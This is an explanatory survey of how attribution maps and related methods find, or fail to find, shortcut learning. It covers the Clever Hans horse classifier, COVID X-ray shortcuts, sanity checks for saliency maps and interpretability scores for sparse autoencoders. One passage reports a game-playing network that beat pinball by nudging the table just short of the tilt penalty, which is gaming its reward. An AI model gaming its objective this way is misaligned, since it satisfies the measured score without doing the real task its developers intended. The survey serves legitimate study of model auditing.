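The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially since both mistakes pointed to it. Because the researchers planted the snow rule, the study also provides no evidence about how often classifiers learn such a rule by accident. One retelling, *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022), describes the snow as something the model had learned and the researchers had identified, without mentioning that they had planted it.

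### Tracing the output back through the network

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the other kind of method. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, needs the network's weights and its activations for one input. The user chooses a class, and LRP divides the network's score for that class among the pixels. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, using the rule

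$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the amount that neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to the activation of neuron $j$. Each neuron passes its relevance down in proportion to these contributions. The conservation rule keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer, so the relevance scores of all the pixels $p$ add up to the output $f(x)$.

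Suppose a network gives "horse" a score of 10, with 6 coming from one hidden neuron and 4 from another. Pixel A supplies three quarters of the first neuron's input and pixel B supplies the rest, while B and C contribute equally to the second. Pixel A then gets 4.5, pixel B gets 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, and pixel C gets 2, for a total of 10. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies the same procedure to text, where a word's positive score is evidence for the chosen class and a negative score is evidence against it.

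Conservation alone does not make a map faithful, because a map that gave every pixel an equal share of the score would also add up correctly. The rule has several versions that treat negative contributions differently, and the user has to choose one.

A gradient map shows how sharply the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output itself among the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared the two methods in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), using networks that play the video game Breakout. A good strategy in the game is to dig a tunnel through the side of a brick wall and send the ball behind it. During training, LRP assigned more and more relevance to the tunnel. The gradient maps never highlighted the tunnel, and they marked the area around the ball more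 strongly than the ball itself.

When a network played a pinball video game, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigned almost no relevance to the flippers. The researchers watched it play and saw that it never used them. It scored above human level by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. The network had done what its training rewarded, but it would probably fail on a real table, which tilts after a few strong pushes.

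### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin and colleagues took the name "Clever Hans" from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. In their main example, they compared how well two classifiers recognised horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local patterns in an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The network scored 81.60% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45% in average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures containing the object above the others.

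In the LRP maps, the network's relevance was on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was mostly in the bottom left corner, where some photographs had a source tag with copyright information. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, and users of the benchmark had not noticed it.

The researchers then edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from car to horse. These counterfactual tests are stronger evidence than the map because they show that the tag changed the output.

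The network's ordinary scores beat the Fisher vector classifier's by 14 to 34 points on cats, cows, dogs and sheep, but by only about one point on horses. In hindsight, a developer might have asked why the gap on horses was so small, but could not have traced it to the corner of the photograph from the scores alone.

The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture. It classified a photograph of a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. The neural network still treated the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat.

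### Grouping many maps into strategies

Each map explains one prediction. A developer who looks at twenty maps may miss a rule that the model uses on a few per cent of inputs, and nobody can study thousands of maps carefully. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups.

SpRAy first computes an LRP map for every image of interest and shrinks the maps to the same small size. It then links similar maps and applies spectral clustering, a method that finds groups with many links inside them and few between them. The clustering also produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues. If the maps form $k$ well-separated groups, the first $k$ eigenvalues are close to zero and the next is clearly larger, so the position of the jump suggests the number of groups. A person then looks at examples from each group and decides what they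 have in common.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs, SpRAy found four groups:

- a horse with a rider
- a source tag in a portrait-format photograph
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in a landscape-format photograph

The hurdles help explain how the classifier scored so well when only a fifth of the photographs had the tag. SpRAy seems to have separated photographs with the same tag into two groups, portrait and landscape, because the tag appeared in different positions, so it could miss a shortcut whose position varies from picture to picture.

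SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound in the horse comparison. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. In aeroplane photographs, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had already inspected maps for all twenty categories by eye and missed the shortcut, which is good evidence that grouping the maps helps to find such problems.

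*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger collections and plotted the maps in two dimensions so that people could look for groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied SpRAy to handwritten digits, with half of the zeros coloured red. The maps for zeros formed two groups, one based on colour and the other on shape. This was an easier problem than the aeroplane case, because the researchers had added the colour themselves and knew what to look for.

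### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high scores on held-out data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and examined what those networks had learned.

In the usual training data, the 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of images taken from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the label perfectly.

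The networks did well on held-out X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on held-out images from that data and poorly on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts, since its positive and negative images came from the same region.

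The researchers checked some other explanations for the loss. Simpler models did no better. Counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it didn't help either, which makes it less likely that the loss came from the two datasets defining the disease differently.

Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. But they also often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the outline of the heart and laterality markers (letters that show which side of the body is left or right). Radiologists do not normally use these to look for COVID-19.

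DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and the reverse. The networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also changed the markers and borders. The classifiers reliably changed their answers on these images. Because each image differed from the original in several ways at once, the result does not show how much any one change mattered.

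The researchers swapped the markers between positive and negative X-rays to isolate their effect. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and a marker typical of negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top border of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the networks relied on how patients had been positioned.

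In this case, the drop in performance at other hospitals had already shown that something was wrong. The maps suggested causes, which the researchers could then test by editing the images.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that even a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If men are more likely to test positive at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still do well at the second one. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They measured the half of performance that was lost at the second hospital, but not how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts that work at both, so their conclusion is less certain than the drop itself.

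### Models trained without labels

Many developers no longer train an image classifier from scratch. They take a model that someone else trained on a large collection of images without task labels, use it to turn each image into a list of numbers called a representation, and train a small classifier on those numbers. If the representation depends on a shortcut, every classifier built on it may depend on that shortcut too.

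In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts with BiLRP, an extension of LRP. BiLRP takes two images that the model represents as similar and divides the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image. The user does not need to choose a task or supply labels.

Kauffmann and colleagues also tested PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images. They used its representations to build a COVID-19 classifier from a mixture of X-rays much like the one DeGrave and colleagues had criticised. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every X-ray from the American hospital correctly, but in the more varied public collection it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented two positive X-rays as similar partly because both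 had text on them. A developer could have found the high error rate by splitting the score by source, but that requires knowing where each X-ray came from, which BiLRP does not.

General-purpose models had similar faults. CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. A truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5% accuracy when the researchers added the logo to every picture. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, used the truck itself. But on photographs of fish, all three responded to the people holding the fish and hardly at all to the fish themselves. When every photograph included a person, so that a person's presence no longer helped to identify the species, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

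The differences between the models suggest that the data are only part of the cause. Kauffmann and colleagues think CLIP emphasises text and faces because these help it match a picture with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by comparing different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is easy to match across crops.

Another experiment examined a detector that inspects manufactured goods by comparing a photograph of each product with photographs of defect-free ones and flagging those that differ too much. Ordinary pixel maps placed most of the relevance on the defects, but some on the background. The researchers then divided the relevance by spatial frequency, which separates fine detail from broad shapes, and found that the background relevance came mostly from very fine detail. That detail depended on how the software had resized the photographs. When they used a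 better resizing method, which smooths such detail away, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. A developer would have had little reason to expect this, since the new method improved the photographs.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every defect or anomaly detector it examined used shortcuts in at least some cases. Kauffmann and colleagues present their later work as the first to show that shortcuts are widespread in unsupervised learning, but that can be true at most for the representation models.

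### Where a shortcut sits inside a network

If a few neurons carried a shortcut and nothing else, a developer could find them and switch them off. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) tested how far shortcuts are isolated in this way. In one of its datasets, which contains photographs of skin lesions, coloured calibration patches appear in 47% of the benign training photographs and none of the malignant ones, so a network can learn that a patch means the lesion is harmless. A ResNet-18 network recognised 57% of malignant lesions in ordinary test photographs, but only 37% after the researchers inserted a patch.

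They gave each neuron in the last layer before the output a score for how much it responded to the patch. For neuron $i$ and image $j$, they made a heat map, kept only its strongest region $b_{ij}$, and compared that with the known area of the patch, $m_j$. The score is the average overlap,

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{|b_{ij} \cap m_j|}{|b_{ij}|}.$$

A score near 1 means the neuron's strongest region is nearly always on the patch. In ResNet-18 the scores ran from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons consistently responded to the patch and others to the lesion, but many switched between the two from one photograph to the next.

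Disconnecting the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with patches from 37% to only 40%. The researchers then searched the whole network for connections that mattered mainly for benign photographs with patches, and removed them. Accuracy on malignant lesions with patches rose to about 45%, but accuracy on those without patches fell from 57% to 49%. Part of what the network used to recognise the patch apparently also helped it to recognise cancer. However, the researchers removed about a fifth of the network's connections, which could have reduced accuracy by itself.

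Le and colleagues could not find a clear set of patch neurons in vision transformers, a newer type of network that compares all parts of an image with each other. The average score was 0.23, against 0.40 in ResNet-18. The heat maps for these neurons were also more spread out, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the network and how much from the maps.

A network can also contain information about a shortcut without depending on it. When Le and colleagues retrained only the final layer of ResNet-18 on balanced data, accuracy on the worst group rose from 37% to 71%, while the average patch score of the neurons barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. The activations still represented the patch, but the output depended on it less.

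### A statistical test over a whole dataset

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, found a similar gap between what a model represents and what it uses. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. In one training set, all but 50 of the 10,000 photographs showed either a blond woman or a man who was not blond. A probe could predict gender from the activations of the network trained on this set with an AUC of 0.982. A network trained on more balanced data relied on gender much less, but the probe's AUC was still 0.972, so probing did little to show which network used the shortcut.

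Their alternative, called OSCAR, uses attribution maps from three models: the model under audit, a model trained for the same task on data balanced by the suspected attribute, such as sex, and a model that predicts the attribute itself. To produce one ranking of regions per model, OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions in each map by importance, and takes each region's median rank over the whole test set.

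If the audited model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the sex classifier. But two face classifiers might both rank the middle of the picture highly for innocent reasons. OSCAR therefore computes a partial correlation, which removes the similarity that the balanced model can explain. If $r_{TS}$ is the correlation between the audited model and the sex classifier, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{SB}$ are their correlations with the balanced model, then

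$$\rho = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}.$$

For example, let $r_{TB}=0.7$ and $r_{SB}=0.8$. If $r_{TS}=0.6$, the partial correlation is only 0.09, so the balanced model explains nearly all of the agreement between the audited model and the sex classifier. If $r_{TS}=0.9$, the partial correlation is 0.79, so the audited model shares much more with the sex classifier than the task would explain. OSCAR tests whether a value could be due to chance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and recomputing the partial correlation each time.

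Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, using training data in which the label was strongly associated with gender or sex. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. When the researchers added training examples that broke the association, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces. The results were also stable when they retrained the models from different random seeds, which is encouraging because individual maps often vary.

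In the face networks, the regions that contributed most to the correlation included the lower part of the face. As a check, the researchers reduced the influence of such regions in one network, and its accuracy on the worst group rose from 21% to 75%. When they used shuffled regions instead, accuracy stayed at 21% on average. The evidence for chest X-rays is much weaker. The same method raised worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% in one network and slightly lowered it in another. Signs of sex may be spread across a chest X-ray, which would leave no small region to suppress.

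The significance test probably overstates how certain the results are. The maps came from Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map and then enlarges it, so neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks, but shuffling treats those regions as independent. OSCAR also needs images that line up, such as cropped faces, and it cannot correct for maps that misdescribe the model.

A more basic limit is that someone has to name the suspected attribute and have labels for it. OSCAR could have tested whether the horse classifier relied on source tags, but only after someone had noticed the tags and recorded which photographs had them. SpRAy doesn't need the attribute named or labelled in advance, but a person still has to recognise what a group of maps has in common. Hagos and colleagues also cite evidence that post-hoc explanations can fail to reveal shortcuts that nobody already suspects.

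## How often explanations miss a shortcut nobody has guessed

To count the shortcuts that explanations miss, researchers must know which models have one, so they usually plant it themselves. They add a mark to the training examples of one class, train a model, and confirm that it relies on the mark by adding and removing the mark. Then they check whether the explanations reveal it. They also examine models trained without the mark, because a method that flags every model is useless. Auditors now apply the same design to language models with planted behaviours.

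### A marker in the corner

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written with the help of an AI model, gives a small example with two networks trained to tell cats from automobiles in tiny photographs. Both used the same photographs, but for the second network Birchfield added a white five-by-five-pixel square to the top-left corner of every automobile picture.

| Accuracy | Clean test photographs | Marked test photographs |
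|---|---|---|
| Network trained without the marker | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Network trained with the marker | 63.0% | 98.0% |

Birchfield then recorded where each attribution map was brightest. For the network trained with the marker, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the square in 100% of marked photographs and 92% of clean ones. The corresponding figures for a plain gradient map were 96% and 56%. For the other network, neither kind of map peaked there on any marked photograph. The square covers 25 of 1,024 pixels, so a randomly placed peak would land in it about 2% of the time.

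The maps did well, but the test was about as easy as it could be, because Birchfield knew exactly where the marker was and could count the peaks inside a fixed square. Someone who didn't know about the marker would see a bright patch over an empty corner of a clean photograph and might well take it for noise. Birchfield adds that such tools expose a shortcut "only if you know to check".

### Maps that barely depend on the model

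Some saliency maps look convincing even when the model has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal as the learning disappears.

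Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change however many layers they randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, did not change either. The maps from these two methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. A user who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may conclude that the network recognises the bird by its shape, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

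Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After the researchers had randomised many layers, the bird was still visible in its map. But the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately. A user who looks only at which areas are bright would miss this change.

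In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than guessing on new pictures. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, and integrated gradients still showed the digit clearly enough that a user could mistake the map for a legitimate one.

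Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the weights and the labels. The map can still highlight the wrong part of the picture.

### Which faults the maps expose

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers and tested which ones attribution maps reveal. To create a shortcut, they pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network got 97% right on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, so it could clearly use the background.

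The maps did place much of their weight on the background. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against an ideal map that highlighted only the background. The other two scored below 0.1. The paper also reports scores of 0.78 to 0.98 against a more lenient standard, but that standard includes each method's own map of the empty background, so the scores partly measure how consistent each method's maps are with one another.

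The maps were much less useful for other faults. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as the map from a network trained on the correct label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. When they randomised a network's upper layers, several methods produced nearly unchanged maps. These included one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used in the horse-classifier study.

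The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend each model. The median rating for a sound model was 4 with two of the methods and 3 with the third. The model with the background shortcut had medians of 2, 2 and 3, and some testers still recommended it. Testers rejected models trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. They can't detect a shortcut this way on pictures where it works, because the predictions are correct.

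### Forcing a model to use the planted feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a problem with the sky-and-bamboo test. A network they trained on the same data did well when shown the animal alone, the background alone, or both together. We therefore can't say that a correct map should highlight only the background, and a map that highlights the dog may be right.

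They solved this by making the rest of the picture useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, labelled each one by tossing a coin, and then altered only the pictures labelled positive, for example by adding a watermark. A model that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most 50%, so a network that gets more than 95% right must be using it. More generally, if each picture keeps its true label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the other one, the limit for a model that ignores the alteration is $\max(r, 1-r)$.

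Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes of brightness or hue. Seventy of the networks passed 95% accuracy. Nearly all the attribution in their maps should have fallen in the altered region, but none of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which scores a feature by its average effect when added to different combinations of the other features. When the alteration covered 40% of the picture, SHAP put 69% of its attribution there, about halfway between the 40% expected from a random map and the 100% of a perfect one.

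The maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. The networks had probably learned to detect the watermark and to output "negative" without it. A negative answer would then depend on something missing from the picture, which a heat map has no good way to show. LIME can grey out a watermark and measure how the answer changes, but it cannot add a watermark to a picture that lacks one. In a hospital, a model might classify an X-ray as healthy because the image lacks another clinic's tag, while the map highlights the lungs. Birchfield's Grad-CAM maps did detect the missing marker, but that marker had always been in the same corner.

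Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The classifier was more than 97% accurate, so it had to be using those words. Many people read a network's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its summary of the review, as a measure of importance. The articles received 8.6% of the attention weight, little more than their 7.9% share of the text. Another kind of classifier first selects a few words and then decides from those alone. In the simple version of the test, it selected the right articles almost perfectly. When half of each review contained decoy articles unrelated to the label, it often selected those too.

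### Shortcuts the user does not know about

In all of these tests, whoever judged the map knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know where to look in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. The shortcuts they planted were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

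The researchers first confirmed which models were faulty and which were sound. They added the shortcut to pictures that the model had not placed in the favoured class and counted how many moved into that class. A model counted as faulty if more than 85% moved, and as sound if fewer than 10% moved for every shortcut and class.

A user who already suspects the tag can look at a tagged picture and see that a faulty model's maps highlight it. In the hand X-rays, maps from four attribution methods had similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 when compared with an ideal map showing only the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

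The maps also highlighted the tag in sound models that ignored it. For the hand X-rays, the similarity to the tag-only map was 0.46 to 0.61. For the dog photographs, it was 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty model. The plain gradient map scored higher for the sound dog model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A user checking dog classifiers for a tag in this way could easily have rejected the wrong one. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) had earlier suggested that some methods are also more likely than others to assign importance to unimportant features.

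A user who does not suspect the tag may have only untagged pictures to look at. The researchers simulated this by comparing maps of untagged pictures from faulty and sound models. For Guided Backpropagation the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75, so its maps hardly distinguished the two. For the other three methods it was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. But a user would need a sound model for comparison to notice this difference, and it might not point to the tag, which is not in the picture.

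The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Only some were warned about possible shortcuts. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed model. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
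|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. People who saw an explanation rated it 3, compared with 4 for those who saw none, so the explanations may have made them a little more cautious. With a warning, only people who saw concept scores from TCAV rejected it. These scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures, so someone must already have thought of the tag and supplied pictures of it.

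In the workshop paper *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue that similarity scores like these are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between types of explanation. They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted shortcut, they trained 200 models on pictures of simple shapes, 100 that used the shortcut and 100 that did not. They taught the classifier to recognise which kind of model an explanation came from, using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 60.

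The classifier often succeeded where a person would see nothing unusual. It did best on heat maps and lists of influential training examples, and it did especially well on pictures from the favoured class that did not contain the shortcut. It did much worse when the shortcut was faint noise over the whole picture. So the explanations often contained information about the shortcut that people could not see, and a better way of reading them might recover it. But building this classifier required 200 models and a known shortcut, which a developer with one model and no suspicion would not have. Nobody has shown that a classifier trained on one shortcut can recognise another.

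### Why two different models can get the same attribution

Better maps may not solve the problem, because some popular methods discard the information users need. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some baseline:

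$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\left[f(X)\right].$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$, and $\mu$ is the baseline, such as the training data or a single blank image. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, it gives each feature the score that feature's function would get alone.

If a model $f$ has one feature, the baseline is 0 and the input is 0.8, the attribution must be $f(0.8) - f(0)$. Each of the following three models is made of two straight lines.

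| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.7 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 0.9 | Attribution at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 0.5 by the midpoint, then stays flat | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Stays at 0 until 0.6, then climbs | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Rises to 0.8 by the midpoint, then falls | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

A small increase in the feature does nothing in the first model, raises the output in the second and lowers it in the third, yet all three get an attribution of 0.5. Conversely, a model that always outputs 0.5 behaves exactly like the first one near 0.8, but its attribution is 0. The attribution depends on what the model does at the baseline, which may be far from the input the user is asking about.

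The theorem extends this to any number of features. Suppose a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours of a model near an input, such as whether it responds to a watermark or ignores it. Call the user's sensitivity the chance of noticing the response when it exists, and the specificity the chance of correctly saying that there is none. Any rule based only on the attribution then satisfies

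$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

in the worst case. A coin toss achieves one half for each. Always answering "it responds" achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

The theorem requires that the baseline include points outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also requires that the possible models be flexible enough to behave in either way near the input while being piecewise linear elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem does not apply, and most attribution methods give the right answer. The theorem also does not cover plain gradients or LIME, because they are not complete. A gradient reliably shows how a smooth model responds to a small enough change, but not to a large one.

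The guarantee also concerns the worst case over all such models, and training might mostly produce easier ones. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether attributions showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. On tabular data, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to chance, but they treated each pixel as a separate feature. People usually look at whole patches of an attribution map, so the image experiments are weaker evidence than the tabular ones about attributions as people use them.

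Correlated features cause a further difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) at once. Suppose wheezing and asthma nearly always occur together, and two training runs produce equally accurate models, one relying on wheezing and the other on asthma. A faithful ranking has to put a different feature first for each model, so it can't be stable, which would require the same order for both. Leaving the two features tied avoids this conflict but makes the ranking incomplete.

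None of this prevents a user from finding out how a model behaves, because the user can query it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that $n$ random queries detect a model's response to a feature with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

without ever raising a false alarm. Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest response that matters, $\delta$ is how far the feature may change, and $L$ is a known limit on how steeply the output can vary. If the output must move by at least 1% when the feature changes by up to 5%, and $L$ is 1, each query has a 40% chance of revealing the response, and five queries have a 92% chance.

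Repeated queries are reliable, but the number needed grows very quickly with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten pixels where a watermark might be takes about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. That fits a chance per query of roughly $0.4^{10}$, or one in 9,500. A user who already suspects the watermark can avoid most of these queries by erasing it from a few dozen pictures and seeing whether the model's answers change.

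### Good scores for language models that have learned nothing

Researchers who study language models have run into the same problem with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so a language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "mentions of legal contracts". A second model uses the description to predict where the feature is active. A high score for these predictions seems to show that the autoencoder has found something meaningful.

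Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the randomisation test to this procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. In many settings, the descriptions for the randomised models scored about as well as those for the trained models. The gap narrowed as model size increased.

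The scores carried some information, because they fell close to chance in a control experiment where the researchers gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared. In a randomised model, by contrast, a word enters the network in the same form every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on one word. A description that names the word will then predict the feature's activity well. The description is correct, but it reflects the text and not anything the model has learned.

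Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in deeper layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In randomised models the features stayed tied to one or a few words.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and instead fixed some parts of the autoencoder at or near random values, training the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test that edits the model's knowledge through the features. One version still had room to learn its feature directions, because they only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8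 with their random starting points, which allows a component of up to 0.6 in a learned direction.

That objection doesn't apply to their other experiment, in which they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones, so an autoencoder is likely to miss the feature for a shortcut that affects only a few inputs.

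*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the scores depend more on how the scoring is done than on the design of the autoencoder. The scoring choices include the text collection, the examples drawn from it, the model that writes the description and the wording of that description.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, showed that the scoring data can also contain a shortcut. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model sees a description and some passages with certain words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the description. In the stored tests for GPT-2 small, a widely studied model, passages where the feature was active had an average of 1.9 marks, compared with 3.6 where it was inactive, because the software used a looser standard for how many words to mark in the inactive passages.

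A rule that only counts the marks, given how many the inactive passages carry, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. On 500 new features, a rule that estimated that number from the unlabelled passages still reached 90.2%, against 84.4% for the language models. This resembles the text-only model that did well on X-ray questions without being given any X-rays.

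The language models had not necessarily used the shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of passage had similar marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, while the accuracy of the one original scorer that Chen could still run changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Chen also did not find that published rankings of features or autoencoders were wrong. On new passages without the position and marking cues, a commercial scoring model's predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.331 when it read the right description and at 0.013 when it read another feature's. The descriptions contain information about when features are active, but a high score on the original tests is poor evidence of how much.

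### What a user can conclude from a map

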